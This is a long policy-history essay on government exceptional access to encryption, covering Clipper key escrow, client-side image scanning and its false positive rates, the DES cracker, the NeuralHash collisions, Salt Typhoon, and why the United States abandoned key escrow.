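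Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, answered the premise that criminals would evade escrow by using other encryption in *Wired* in 1994. Criminals could already buy encryption, he wrote, but few did, because everyone in a conspiracy needed the same expensive equipment and the discipline to use it. He worried about cheap telephones that would encrypt every call for people who had made no effort to hide. By his reasoning, escrow could be worth having even if careful criminals evaded it, because most criminals are careless. Levy and Robinson made the same assumption about messaging services.

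A good deal of evidence supports Baker's view. Few Instagram users turned on encryption when it was optional. Platforms still send the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children millions of reports a year from services that openly scan, so many offenders evidently stay on them. But drug dealers paid for Encrochat, an encrypted phone service that French and Dutch police eventually took over by sending users a doctored update. Organised criminals would probably switch, while many people who commit crimes alone probably would not.

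The group also questioned how badly the police needed the access. In 1992 an FBI unit had warned that within three years no more than 40 percent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. This did not happen, and the group concluded in 2015 that surveillance had become easier overall. But the FBI made its forecast long before end-to-end encryption became the default on popular apps, so the forecast's failure is weak evidence about the present.

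### Two panels that left the question open

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, took up the dispute in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). According to IT World Canada's *US report proposes framework for government to get at encrypted data*, the committee accepted that access would weaken a product's security to some degree and that the lack of access hampers investigations. It gave policymakers eight questions to ask of any proposal, on matters such as effectiveness, security, cost and international consequences. Bellovin and colleagues used these questions to assess CLEAR.

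The committee recommended neither a mandate nor a ban, but this is weak evidence that its members were undecided. Its chairman, Fred Cate, explained in FCW's *Inconclusive encryption report straddles ongoing policy debate* (2018) that the committee's funders had required it to avoid specific recommendations.

The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, and Princeton University assembled a more varied group that included Landau, Rivest, former FBI general counsel Jim Baker (no connection with Stewart Baker) and former NSA deputy director Chris Inglis. The group's paper, *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), rejected as a caricature the idea that people should stop looking for ways to give access. It also rejected the claim that the police cannot protect the public without access to everything. The group wrote that developers can build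 systems that let a third party in, but its members had "significant disagreement" about whether the law should require such systems.

The Carnegie group concentrated on phones, where its members found more common ground than on messages. They neither endorsed nor ruled out any approach, but they asked for eight conditions, including a warrant for each search and a design that nobody could use for mass surveillance. Rivest and Landau could sign the group's report as well as *Keys Under Doormats* because the 2015 paper had asked for concrete proposals and the report set out how to test them.

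Some computer scientists want continued research into exceptional access systems as well as tests. Varia (2018) called for this research in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*. Levy and Robinson complained that people were vilified for "daring to work on this as a problem". If they were right, opposition to the research partly explains why no mature design exists, and the lack of one is weaker evidence that none is possible.

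### Scanning: how many of the flagged messages would be innocent

Client-side scanning leaves the keys with Anna and Ben, so the objections about stolen keys and forward secrecy do not apply. The 2021 group relied mainly on three other claims: scanners would flag too many innocent people, offenders would evade them, and governments would widen the search. They illustrated the first with a scanner that is wrong about one message in a thousand. On the largest services, staff would then have to assess millions of messages a day.

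All the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose a service carries ten billion messages a day, one in a million is illegal, and the scanner catches 90 percent of the illegal ones. It then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 illegal messages. It also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the legal ones, or about ten million, which is about 1,100 innocent messages for every illegal one it flags.

If p is the share of messages that are illegal, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the innocent share of flagged messages is (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pd]. When p is tiny, f matters far more than d.

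| Illegal share | False positive rate | Innocent messages flagged per day | Illegal messages flagged per day | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,999,990 | 9,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 900,000 | 91.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 52.6% |

If a reviewer spends thirty seconds on each message, reviewing the messages in the first row would take about 83,000 hours a day, or more than 10,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Abelson and colleagues put Facebook's entire force of human moderators at 15,000. The reviewers would also be looking at ten million private messages a day from people who had done nothing wrong.

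Published accuracy figures can hide the problem. In 2022 the European Commission cited a claim by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation that sells detection software, that its classifier could find 80 percent of the abuse images in a collection and that 99.9 percent of what it flagged would be abuse. The second figure depends on how common abuse images are in the collection. If we assume they made up half of it, the classifier wrongly flagged about one innocent picture in 1,250. Run on ten billion pictures of which one in a million is illegal, the same classifier would flag 8,000 illegal pictures and eight million innocent ones, so about 0.1 percent of its flags would be correct.

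Supporters of scanning can dispute the inputs. A provider could scan only pictures, or only high-risk services, or wait for several flags from one account before anyone looked. Waiting helps less than it seems to, because false flags tend to recur on the same accounts. Parents who photograph a baby in the bath, for example, tend to do it more than once.

### Matching known images

Errors are far rarer when the phone only compares fingerprints with a list of confirmed abuse images. Apple reported three false matches when it checked 100 million innocent photographs against the National Center's list. At that rate, ten billion pictures would produce about 300 false matches, compared with ten million in the first example. Apple also planned to have an employee check an account's matches only once there were thirty. It assumed one error per million pictures, a higher rate than it had measured.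 At the assumed rate, someone with a million photographs would have one false match on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of thirty is below 1 in 10³².

Accidental errors are therefore a weak objection to matching known images. Abelson and colleagues reproduced two pairs of unrelated photographs that shared a fingerprint, from a collection of 14 million, but they worried more about deliberate false matches. Someone could doctor a harmless picture so that it matched the list and send it to an enemy or to thousands of people. People produced such pictures within 48 hours after Apple's fingerprinting code was published.

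Child-protection bodies stress the difference between the two methods. The Internet Watch Foundation defends fingerprint matching because trained analysts have confirmed every image on its list, and the software collects no information about pictures that do not match. Each copy that continues to circulate also does further harm to the child shown in it. The National Center welcomed Apple's plan for these reasons. Their reply largely answers the false-alarm objection for known images, but not for new images or grooming.

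### Evasion and widening

Offenders can alter a picture until its fingerprint changes. Abelson and colleagues cited an experiment in which Shubham Jain and two co-authors did this for 99.9 percent of the images they tried, with changes people could barely see. Loosening the match to catch the altered copies would have increased the number of flagged pictures by orders of magnitude. Offenders can use the same trick against scanners on company servers, but a scanner on a phone is easier to defeat because they can take it apart and test pictures against it in private. As with encryption, the trick mostly protects people who make an effort, at least until somebody puts it into an easy-to-use app.

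The worry is that scanning will widen to other material, because a scanner that matches image fingerprints looks for whatever is on its list. Outsiders cannot easily check the list, since possessing the pictures behind it is a crime. Apple's safeguard was to accept only fingerprints that child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied. The 2021 group asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. They also noted that, under pressure, Apple could change the threshold of thirty matches and the limit to photos bound for iCloud.

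Scanning has gone beyond its stated or original purpose before. In 2009 China required computer makers to supply a filter called Green Dam, which was supposedly meant to block pornography but also searched for the name of the banned religious movement Falun Gong. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, a method that companies had first used widely against child abuse. Many people would approve of that extension, but it shows how easily a company can add a new target. However, nobody is known to have slipped political material into the American or British lists in more than a decade of scanning on company servers.

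Levy and Robinson replied to the 2021 group in a July 2022 paper. They wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, and suggested that child-protection groups in several countries could jointly vouch for the list of material to scan for. That would make secret additions harder, but it would not stop a parliament from openly ordering new ones. Computer scientists have no special ability to predict whether parliaments would do so.

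### Technical facts and judgements

Each claim in the two arguments is part technical fact and part judgement.

| Claim | What is technical fact | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity brings flaws | Access adds components, and published designs have had serious flaws | How many flaws would survive years of public review |
| Keys become targets | One stolen key can expose many people | How likely a theft is, and how far slower access would reduce the risk |
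| Forward secrecy is lost | Known ways of escrowing message keys rule it out | Whether the evidence gained is worth the loss |
| Unacceptable governments get in | A key works for anyone who holds it | Which governments would get access, and whether they would have got it anyway |
| Criminals switch | Software without built-in access is easy to obtain | How many offenders would bother |
| Scanners flag innocent people | If illegal messages are rare, most flags are wrong unless errors are rarer still | The real error rates, and how much review of private messages is tolerable |
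| Offenders evade scanners | Small changes to a picture can defeat matching | How many offenders would make them |
| Governments widen the search | The software can look for anything on its list | Whether governments would extend the list, and to what |

The group did not estimate the chance of a serious breach in any of its three reports. Its technical objections are weakest against a slow procedure, run by the manufacturer, for phones that the police have already seized. Such a procedure needs no escrow of message keys, each search requires a physical device, and the keys it does use can stay offline between requests. This is also the area where the Carnegie group thought agreement was most likely.

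## What technical demonstrations changed

In their three reports, the cryptographers mostly predicted what would go wrong. A few times, someone has broken a working system, or broken into one, where the public could see the result. Officials have usually accepted the technical facts within days or weeks, but whether those facts led them to change policy differs for the Clipper Chip, the DES cipher, Apple's photo scanner and the American telephone network.

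### The Clipper Chip's checksum, 1994

Clipper's escrow worked only if every call carried a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, so the designers made the receiving chip refuse to decrypt until it had a valid block. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes the block's three parts: a 32-bit serial number for the sending chip, the 80-bit key for the call (encrypted with that chip's permanent key), and a 16-bit checksum calculated partly from the call's key. Another key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole block.

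The receiving chip did not have the sender's serial number or permanent key, so it could not verify those parts of the block and could test only the checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze experimented with a prototype Tessera card, a plug-in computer card with a chip from the same family. A program could send such a card random blocks until it accepted one, which would take 65,536 tries on average.

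A user who sends the accepted block can talk to someone with an unmodified chip, and the government's cipher still protects the call at full strength. An agent who intercepts the call and unlocks the block finds only a meaningless serial number and key, and so has nothing useful to give the two escrow agencies.

In his draft of May 1994, Blaze put the search at 28 minutes. He acknowledged that this was too long to wait before a telephone call, but the delay matters much less for email, which the Tessera card was designed for. At the same speed, a 32-bit checksum would have taken about three and a half years to defeat. NIST (1994) explained that the block had no room for a longer checksum. Companies had opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the block would stop the call, and had accepted one only if the block stayed within 128 bits. The designers had first planned a 25-bit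 serial number, which would have left 23 bits for the checksum and extended the search to about two and a half days, but they lengthened the serial number so that several manufacturers could make the chips.

The NSA had invited Blaze to its headquarters, given him the cards and agreed that he could publish what he found. Someone passed his draft to the *New York Times*, which ran the story on its front page on 2 June. The NSA did not dispute the flaw. NIST replied the same day, in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, that government researchers had known users could nullify the access feature and had accepted this because doing so took "substantial time and trouble". It added that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to use a different device.

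That was a reasonable reply. Dorothy Denning told Markoff (*Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*, 1994) that the flaw did not undermine Clipper. Martin Hellman thought people would get around the chip, but even he recalled that Oliver North, a security-conscious White House aide in the 1980s, had forgotten that backup tapes held copies of his email. NIST said the NSA had already added safeguards against such attacks to the production version of the Tessera card.

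Seven weeks later Vice President Al Gore offered to consider alternatives to Clipper for computer networks. Markoff (1994), in *Administration Reverses Itself on Wiretapping Technology*, described the offer as a compromise with Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress who had introduced a bill to relax export controls. He did not mention the flaw Blaze had found, though the timing suggests it had an effect. Gore was willing to accept private escrow agents and a published cipher, which answered earlier complaints about government control and secrecy, but he still insisted on escrow. The administration went on promoting escrow, later under the name "key recovery", and until September 1998 it required companies to file key-recovery plans in return for easier exports of DES.

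In a blog post, Blaze wrote that the government abandoned Clipper because of technical flaws, the first of which he had found. In 2011 he made a weaker claim that fits the record better, writing that his paper "may have helped accelerate its demise" and that key escrow would probably have failed anyway.

### The machine that broke DES, 1998

The American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, in 1977 for its unclassified data, and banks and software companies used it widely. Its 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies needed permission to export strong products, and most did not want to make two versions. As the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains, the Clinton administration used these export controls to influence what Americans could buy.

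Officials defended the policy partly by saying that DES was hard to break. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked the NSA's deputy director how long a $3 million supercomputer would need to read one message. The answer was 7,000 years for a 64-bit key. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told senators that it had taken 14,000 computers four months to decrypt one message encrypted with a 56-bit key.

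The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a machine to refute such claims. It connected an ordinary personal computer to about 1,500 custom chips. The chips tried keys in parallel and discarded nearly all the wrong ones, and the computer checked the few that remained. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of about $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and the rest for materials. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of whom worked on the machine full time.

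On 13 July 1998 EFF started the machine on a message that the security company RSA had published as a challenge. The machine found the key 56 hours later, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. At its top speed of 92.6 billion keys a second, it would need nine days to try them all, and would find the right one in four and a half days on average.

Cryptographers already knew that a machine could break DES. Michael Wiener had published plans for a million-dollar one in 1993, and EFF complained that his paper had not brought the issue into public debate. The two cases make a good comparison because Wiener and EFF made nearly the same claim, but only EFF had built a machine.

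William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, called the test "reasonably artificial" in an interview, *Crypto's Key Man* (Briney, 1998), because EFF knew that it had one message and that it was in English. He said the FBI might have to follow a long stream of traffic in real time without knowing the language, or even whether it was text. EFF could answer part of this objection, because its machine had also found the keys to Word, Excel and Eudora files when the team knew only which program had made them. But a machine that needs days for each key is little use for following a conversation as it happens. Reinsch conceded that the test would speed up the move to 128-bit products, which he thought was coming anyway.

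On 16 September, nine weeks after the machine's success, the administration let companies export 56-bit products almost everywhere after a single review, and stopped asking for key-recovery plans in return. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) attributes the change to months of talks with industry, police and privacy groups. At the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), where no one mentioned the machine, deputy chief of staff John Podesta said that in March, four months before EFF's test, Gore had asked for more intensive talks with industry.

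The administration had also lifted export limits on the cipher that EFF had just broken. Senator Patrick Leahy welcomed the change the next day, but pointed out in *Administration's Updated Encryption Policy* (1998) that members of Congress already needed 128-bit encryption to see their own retirement accounts online. Companies could now sell 128-bit products abroad to banks, insurers, health providers and some other customers, but usually still needed a licence to sell them to anyone else there. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) removed most of these limits. EFF's machine may have hastened both steps, but the official explanations do not show that it did.

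The machine's effect on the DES standard is much better documented. When volunteers first broke a DES key in 1997, using thousands of computers over the internet, NIST responded that DES was still adequate for many purposes. In January 1999, NIST wrote in the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, that it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications", citing the $250,000 machine and the 56 hours it took to find a key. It proposed Triple DES, which runs the cipher three times. When NIST adopted the change that November, it again gave the reported attacks as its reason in the Federal Register (1999). It had begun work on a new cipher in January 1997, so the machine probably brought forward a decision that NIST would have made within a few years.

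### False matches against Apple's scanner, 2021

Apple's photo-scanning plan, announced on 5 August 2021, used a function called NeuralHash to compute a fingerprint of each picture. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes its two steps. A neural network first reduces the picture to a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The software then divides that space with 96 fixed planes and writes a 1 or a 0 for each plane, depending on which side the point falls, so each fingerprint has 96 digits. Resizing a picture moves its point only slightly, so the digits normally stay the same.

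A collision is a pair of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Some collisions must exist, because there are far more possible pictures than fingerprints, but they rarely happen by chance. An attacker who has a copy of the network can create one by calculating how each pixel moves the point and adjusting the pixels until the point is on the desired side of every plane.

Apple had already put NeuralHash in its operating system, though it was not yet using it to scan anyone's photos. On 18 August a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of the code. Within hours another researcher, Cory Cornelius, had made a picture with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Apple replied that the reconstructed code was not the final version, according to press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021).

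Security specialists disagreed about what this meant. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple had never seemed to consider how an adversary would attack the system as a whole. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* answered "Not much", since the result was unsurprising. The second view is stronger on the narrow question of what the collision made possible. To frame someone, an attacker would need the fingerprint of a picture on the abuse list, which Apple had encrypted, and would still have to pass the threshold of thirty matches and the employee's check. Apple also planned to test matches on its servers with a second, private function.

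On 3 September, sixteen days after the collision, Apple postponed the plan. It attributed the delay to "feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers, and others" (PBS, *Apple delays plan to scan iPhones for child sex abuse images*, 2021) and did not mention the collision. By then more than ninety organisations had signed a letter asking Apple to drop the plan, and most of their objections would have applied even if the fingerprinting had worked perfectly.

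Apple cancelled its scanning plan on 7 December 2022, the day it announced Advanced Data Protection, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision more fully in a letter to a campaign group that wanted scanning. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves, and he warned of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences" in which a search for one kind of material would lead to searches for others. These reasons are close to the 2021 group's arguments about security and the spread of scanning to other material. He gave no sign that false matches had decided the matter.

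Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) note that several governments still wanted to extend image matching to end-to-end encrypted services through client-side scanning.

### Salt Typhoon, 2024

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build networks that can isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the systems that carriers use for this. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. China has denied involvement.

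The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said on 25 October that they were investigating intrusions by hackers linked to China. On 13 November they confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. The copied information could be especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it might reveal which of its agents the FBI was watching. In December Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said that the group had breached nine American carriers and had probably targeted the calls and texts of fewer than 100 people. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 American companies among the victims, which were spread across 80 countries.

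The official advice changed quickly. On 3 December 2024 Jeff Greene of CISA told reporters that "encryption is your friend" for both texts and calls. Two weeks later CISA published guidance for senior officials and politicians whose phones were likely targets. Its first instruction was to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, and CISA cited the Chinese intrusions as its reason. The FBI was more guarded and recommended "responsibly managed encryption", its usual term for encryption that a provider can undo when it receives a warrant.

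The law changed much less. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 act itself requires carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November after a change of leadership. Neither decision affected carriers' duty to maintain the interception systems. Britain served its order on Apple within weeks of CISA's guidance. Legislators in several countries have since cited the breach when opposing new access powers.

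### Flaws that officials could repair

| Demonstration | First official response | Documented effect | Effect only asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper checksum, 1994 | Same day | None clear; NIST said the NSA had already strengthened later cards | Gore's offer of alternatives, and the end of Clipper |
| DES machine, 1998 | Within weeks | NIST stops supporting DES for many uses | Looser export rules in 1998 and 1999 |
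| NeuralHash collision, 2021 | Same day | None clear; Apple credits "researchers" among others for its pause | The pause and the cancellation |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | About three weeks | CISA tells likely targets to use end-to-end encryption | Later votes against access powers |

The effect of a design flaw on policy depends largely on how the flaw can be fixed. Blaze had shown that users could escape escrow, so the obvious fix was a longer checksum and stricter escrow. His attack did not show that thieves could steal the stored keys, which was the cryptographers' larger worry. Apple could likewise have changed its fingerprint function and kept its plan. DES was different because the fix for its short key was a longer key, which the cryptographers had wanted all along.

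Salt Typhoon is better evidence for the general claim that access systems attract attackers. The carriers had run these systems under legal supervision for many years, and a foreign power still reached them. In 2004 and 2005, intruders had already switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

Supporters of access can still answer that the systems failed through ordinary neglect. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved, reported in February 2025 that the intruders mostly used stolen passwords and in one case probably exploited a flaw that Cisco had fixed in 2018. The intruders also broke into parts of the carriers' networks beyond the wiretapping systems, and could have stolen call records even without the 1994 act. A wiretapping system holds no keys to end-to-end encrypted messages, so the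 breach does not show how secure a small, offline key store for seized phones would be.

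## Why the United States abandoned key escrow

The American government kept trying to establish key escrow for more than four years after Matt Blaze found the flaw in the Clipper Chip. Participants and historians have attributed the policy's defeat to technical criticism, free encryption software, the courts, Congress and the computer industry. They disagree partly because the policy ended in stages. An analyst called the chip dead in January 1995, the White House stopped demanding escrow plans in return for export permits in September 1998, and it lifted most of the remaining export limits by early 2000.

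### From a telephone to "key recovery"

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone with DES, then the standard cipher. The NSA was working on an escrow system, and according to Kalat's *Nervous System*, the official behind it wanted a long public debate before anyone launched it. AT&T's announcement left no time for one. The FBI feared that criminals would buy the device, so its director telephoned AT&T's chief executive and persuaded him to use an escrow chip instead. AT&T recalled the DES version. In return, as Blaze recounts, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

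The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993 as a voluntary standard, hoping that government purchases would draw in other buyers. The response was hostile long before Blaze tested the technology. Kehl and colleagues report that 26 large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association that spring, and that only two of the 320 comments NIST received were favourable. In a March 1994 poll, three months before the *New York Times* reported the flaw he found, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. Only AT&T ever built a full product around the chip.

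That July, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, offering to consider alternatives to the Clipper chip for computer networks but disputing her view of how much export controls were hurting American companies (Gore, 1994). The letter divided the chip's opponents. EFF (1994) declared Clipper "a dead end". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that it could not accept escrow in any form (EPIC, 1994). Senator Patrick Leahy saw "no change in policy" (*Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, 1994). EFF turned out to be right that the chip had no future, and Leahy that the policy had not changed.

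Many opponents also doubted that escrow would stay voluntary. In August 1995 EPIC obtained documents showing that the FBI had concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the law banned the alternatives. Officials had denied throughout 1994 that they planned to control domestic encryption. An MIT course page, *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, links the lasting distrust between the two sides to the contrast between those denials and the FBI's conclusion.

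Officials could still bargain with export permits. The government classified encryption as a munition, and under a 1992 deal companies could easily export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month. In 1995 officials offered to allow exports of software with 64-bit keys if certified private agents held the keys. In July 1996 they presented a new version, called "key recovery", partly as a service to customers who might lose their keys.

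That October they improved the offer. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products, which are about 65,000 times harder to break than 40-bit ones, if they committed to building key recovery. Licences would last six months, and companies that showed no progress could lose them. After the two years, only products with key recovery could exceed 40 bits.

At first this seemed to work. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and membership grew to more than fifty. Jarvis and Martin could not establish how many of them sincerely supported it. Jim Bidzos, RSA's chief executive, took his company into the alliance in October 1996, but within a year he was attacking key recovery in the *New York Times*. He later said that some members had joined only because they did not want to refuse the government outright.

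### Refusal abroad and deadlock at home

A worldwide escrow system needed other governments to take part. In 1997 the United States asked the OECD, an organisation of 29 mostly rich countries, to endorse key escrow. France sided with the United States, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. Britain at first supported the Americans, but the Labour government that took office that May backed away. The OECD's guidelines left each country free to allow lawful access and did not endorse escrow. In October the European Commission rejected escrow outright, warning that people who feared monitoring might prefer to stay offline.

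Congress considered opposing bills but enacted neither. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill, drafted largely by the FBI, that would have made it a crime to manufacture or distribute encryption in the United States without a means of government access. The rival Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which Representative Bob Goodlatte first introduced in 1996, would have barred mandatory escrow and freed most exports. The deadlock left existing policy in place, so strong encryption stayed legal within the United States, as the cryptographers wanted, but the export limits they opposed also stayed in force.

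In late 1998 American negotiators persuaded 32 other countries to keep mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits on a common list of controlled exports, but each country could apply the list as it chose. European governments lost interest in following the American lead after reports about ECHELON, an interception network dominated by the United States and Britain that many Europeans suspected was used for commercial spying.

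In 1999 the SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, the administration announced that companies could export nearly all commercial encryption of any key length. Under the detailed rules of January 2000, a company submitted a retail product for a single review and could ship it if it heard nothing within thirty days. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. When the European Union removed controls on exports to its members and close trading partners in June 2000, the United States matched the change within weeks. Diffie and Landau call the September announcement a capitulation, but say it let the administration keep the control over the rules that it would have lost if Congress had written them into law.

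### Eleven participants look back

Jarvis and Martin tried to identify the decisive cause by asking people who had been involved. They approached 55 people between October 2020 and March 2021. About 30 percent replied, and 11 gave video interviews between January and March 2021.

Four of the eleven had worked in the executive branch. Stewart Baker had been the NSA's general counsel, and Richard George had been a technical director there. William Reinsch had run export controls at the Commerce Department, and Bruce McConnell had co-chaired President Clinton's interagency committee on encryption. Bidzos and Douglas Miller, who handled government affairs for the Software Publishers Association, came from industry. Jim Dempsey, Mitch Kapor of EFF and Marc Rotenberg of EPIC had led campaign groups, though Dempsey had been a lawyer for a House subcommittee until 1995. The other two were Dorothy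 Denning, who had defended Clipper, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had opposed it.

The interviewer asked all of them the same questions, normally in the same order. He began with how the policy had developed, whether the administration had given it up at a particular moment, and what the decisive reason was. He then asked how much industry, private cryptographers such as Philip Zimmermann, and the court cases on encryption code had each influenced the policy's course and its end. He finished by asking about its legacy and whether it could happen again.

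| Explanation | Gave it weight | Gave it little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's fear of losing foreign markets | Baker, Bidzos, Dempsey, Denning, McConnell, Reinsch | George |
| Court cases | George, Rotenberg; Baker in part | Denning, McConnell, Schneier |
| Private cryptographers and their software | Nobody quoted | Baker, Dempsey, Denning, George, Kapor, McConnell |
| Expert reports of 1996 and 1997 | Dempsey, Rotenberg | Nobody quoted |
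| Refusal by the OECD and the European Union | Dempsey, Rotenberg | Nobody quoted |
| Congress | McConnell, as a place where industry won support | No question asked |

McConnell's answer carries the most weight because he was at the centre of the policy. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and said officials generally felt by late 1997 that it was too late to hold American companies back. Denning gave industry "maybe the highest role". Reinsch doubted there was a single cause, but said everybody understood the scheme would fail if the companies did not want it to work. Bidzos recalled that when he lobbied Clinton at a fundraising event in late 1997, Clinton told him that he had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution.

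George disagreed, saying he "didn't see industry as being a big influencer". He thought the court rulings had been the main driver, together with public anger about privacy. Jarvis and Martin question whether he could have seen the lobbying from a technical post at the NSA. Their doubt is fair, but it applies as much to Denning and Schneier, who worked outside the government. The study also uses their views on the government's reasons.

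The study has other weaknesses. Its eleven participants were a fifth of those approached, and they were recalling events from about 25 years earlier. No former FBI director took part, and neither did Clinton or Gore. Most participants also had a stake in the answer. Bidzos credited lobbying networks that he had helped to mobilise, and officials who had backed escrow may find it easier to say that Microsoft beat them than that they were wrong. Some evidence from the time supports the participants' account, though. In *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996), the law professor Michael Froomkin already described a government under growing commercial and political pressure to loosen export controls.

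### Free software and the courts

In 1991 Zimmermann, a programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad, and in 1993 customs officials began investigating whether he had broken the export rules. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. PGP showed how hard it was to keep software inside a country, but the interviewees thought it had barely worried policymakers, mainly because ordinary people found it too difficult to use. Baker said the NSA would gladly have left encryption to amateurs and small firms if it could have kept larger companies out, since it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

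Diffie and Landau make a stronger argument about free software in general. By the late 1990s businesses were relying on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and change. An American could publish such a program without encryption, and foreign programmers could then add it. Export controls on finished products did little to prevent this.

Meanwhile three people had sued over the export rules, which treated putting encryption code online as exporting it. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had written a short program that turned a hash function, a tool for checking whether data has changed, into a cipher. The government allowed exports of hash functions but not of his program. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the rules unlawfully required people to get permission before publishing it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999,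 then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final decision on the constitutional question.

Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the code printed in it. Officials allowed the book but classified the disk as a defence article. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to teach encryption code to classes that might include foreign students. Jarvis and Martin write that he won a preliminary injunction in late 1996, but the file they cite is labelled a draft. The district court ruled against him in 1998, and he won on appeal in April 2000, after the rules had changed.

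By late 1997, the courts had given the government mixed results. McConnell said that the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned the cases as relevant to escrow. The courts probably had little to do with the government's loss of confidence that year. They may have mattered more in 1999, when a loss in the Bernstein case could have led to a Supreme Court ruling against the controls.

### Congress, the flaw and the White House

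The interview questions did not mention Congress, and the interviewees said little about its importance. Jarvis and Martin treat this as evidence that Congress was not decisive, but people may leave out a cause they are not asked about. Jarvis and Martin also dispute a 2003 article in which Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields argued that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have killed it by passing the SAFE bill. Goodlatte introduced that bill in 1996, after the chip had failed, so the argument does not explain the failure.

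This explanation fits the export decision of 1999 much better. By then SAFE had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House but 32 short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. Clinton could have blocked the bill with a veto, but it was popular with technology companies whose support Gore wanted for his presidential campaign.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the chip, and Kalat writes that the newspaper story destroyed the last of the public's trust in it. The poll and the comments to NIST suggest that the public already had little trust in the chip. None of the eleven interviewees named the flaw as the deciding factor, although nobody asked them about it directly. Blaze thought the chip's price also doomed it, because it required special hardware when software could encrypt at almost no extra cost.

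Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical arguments probably had "at most a minor impact" on the end of escrow. This is more their own inference than something the interviewees said. They reason that officials could accept that escrow creates a weakness and still think the gain was worth the risk.

Peter Swire, who chaired the White House working group on encryption before the 1999 decision and was not among the eleven, remembered it differently. In *Encryption and Globalization* (Swire and Ahmad 2012), he acknowledges the lobbying and Gore's campaign but maintains that the merits were fundamental to the decision. Over time, he says, officials accepted that the internet needed strong encryption and that no technical fix could give access only to the "good guys". He also gives a central role to the Defense Department, which came to see how much it depended on encryption, leaving the NSA isolated.

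Swire had helped to announce the new policy, so he had some reason to remember it as a reasoned one, and Google, Intel and Microsoft helped to fund the article. But his account is compatible with McConnell's, because McConnell was describing the mood of late 1997 and Swire a decision made two years later. The technical case may have mattered more once officials were already looking for a way to drop key escrow.

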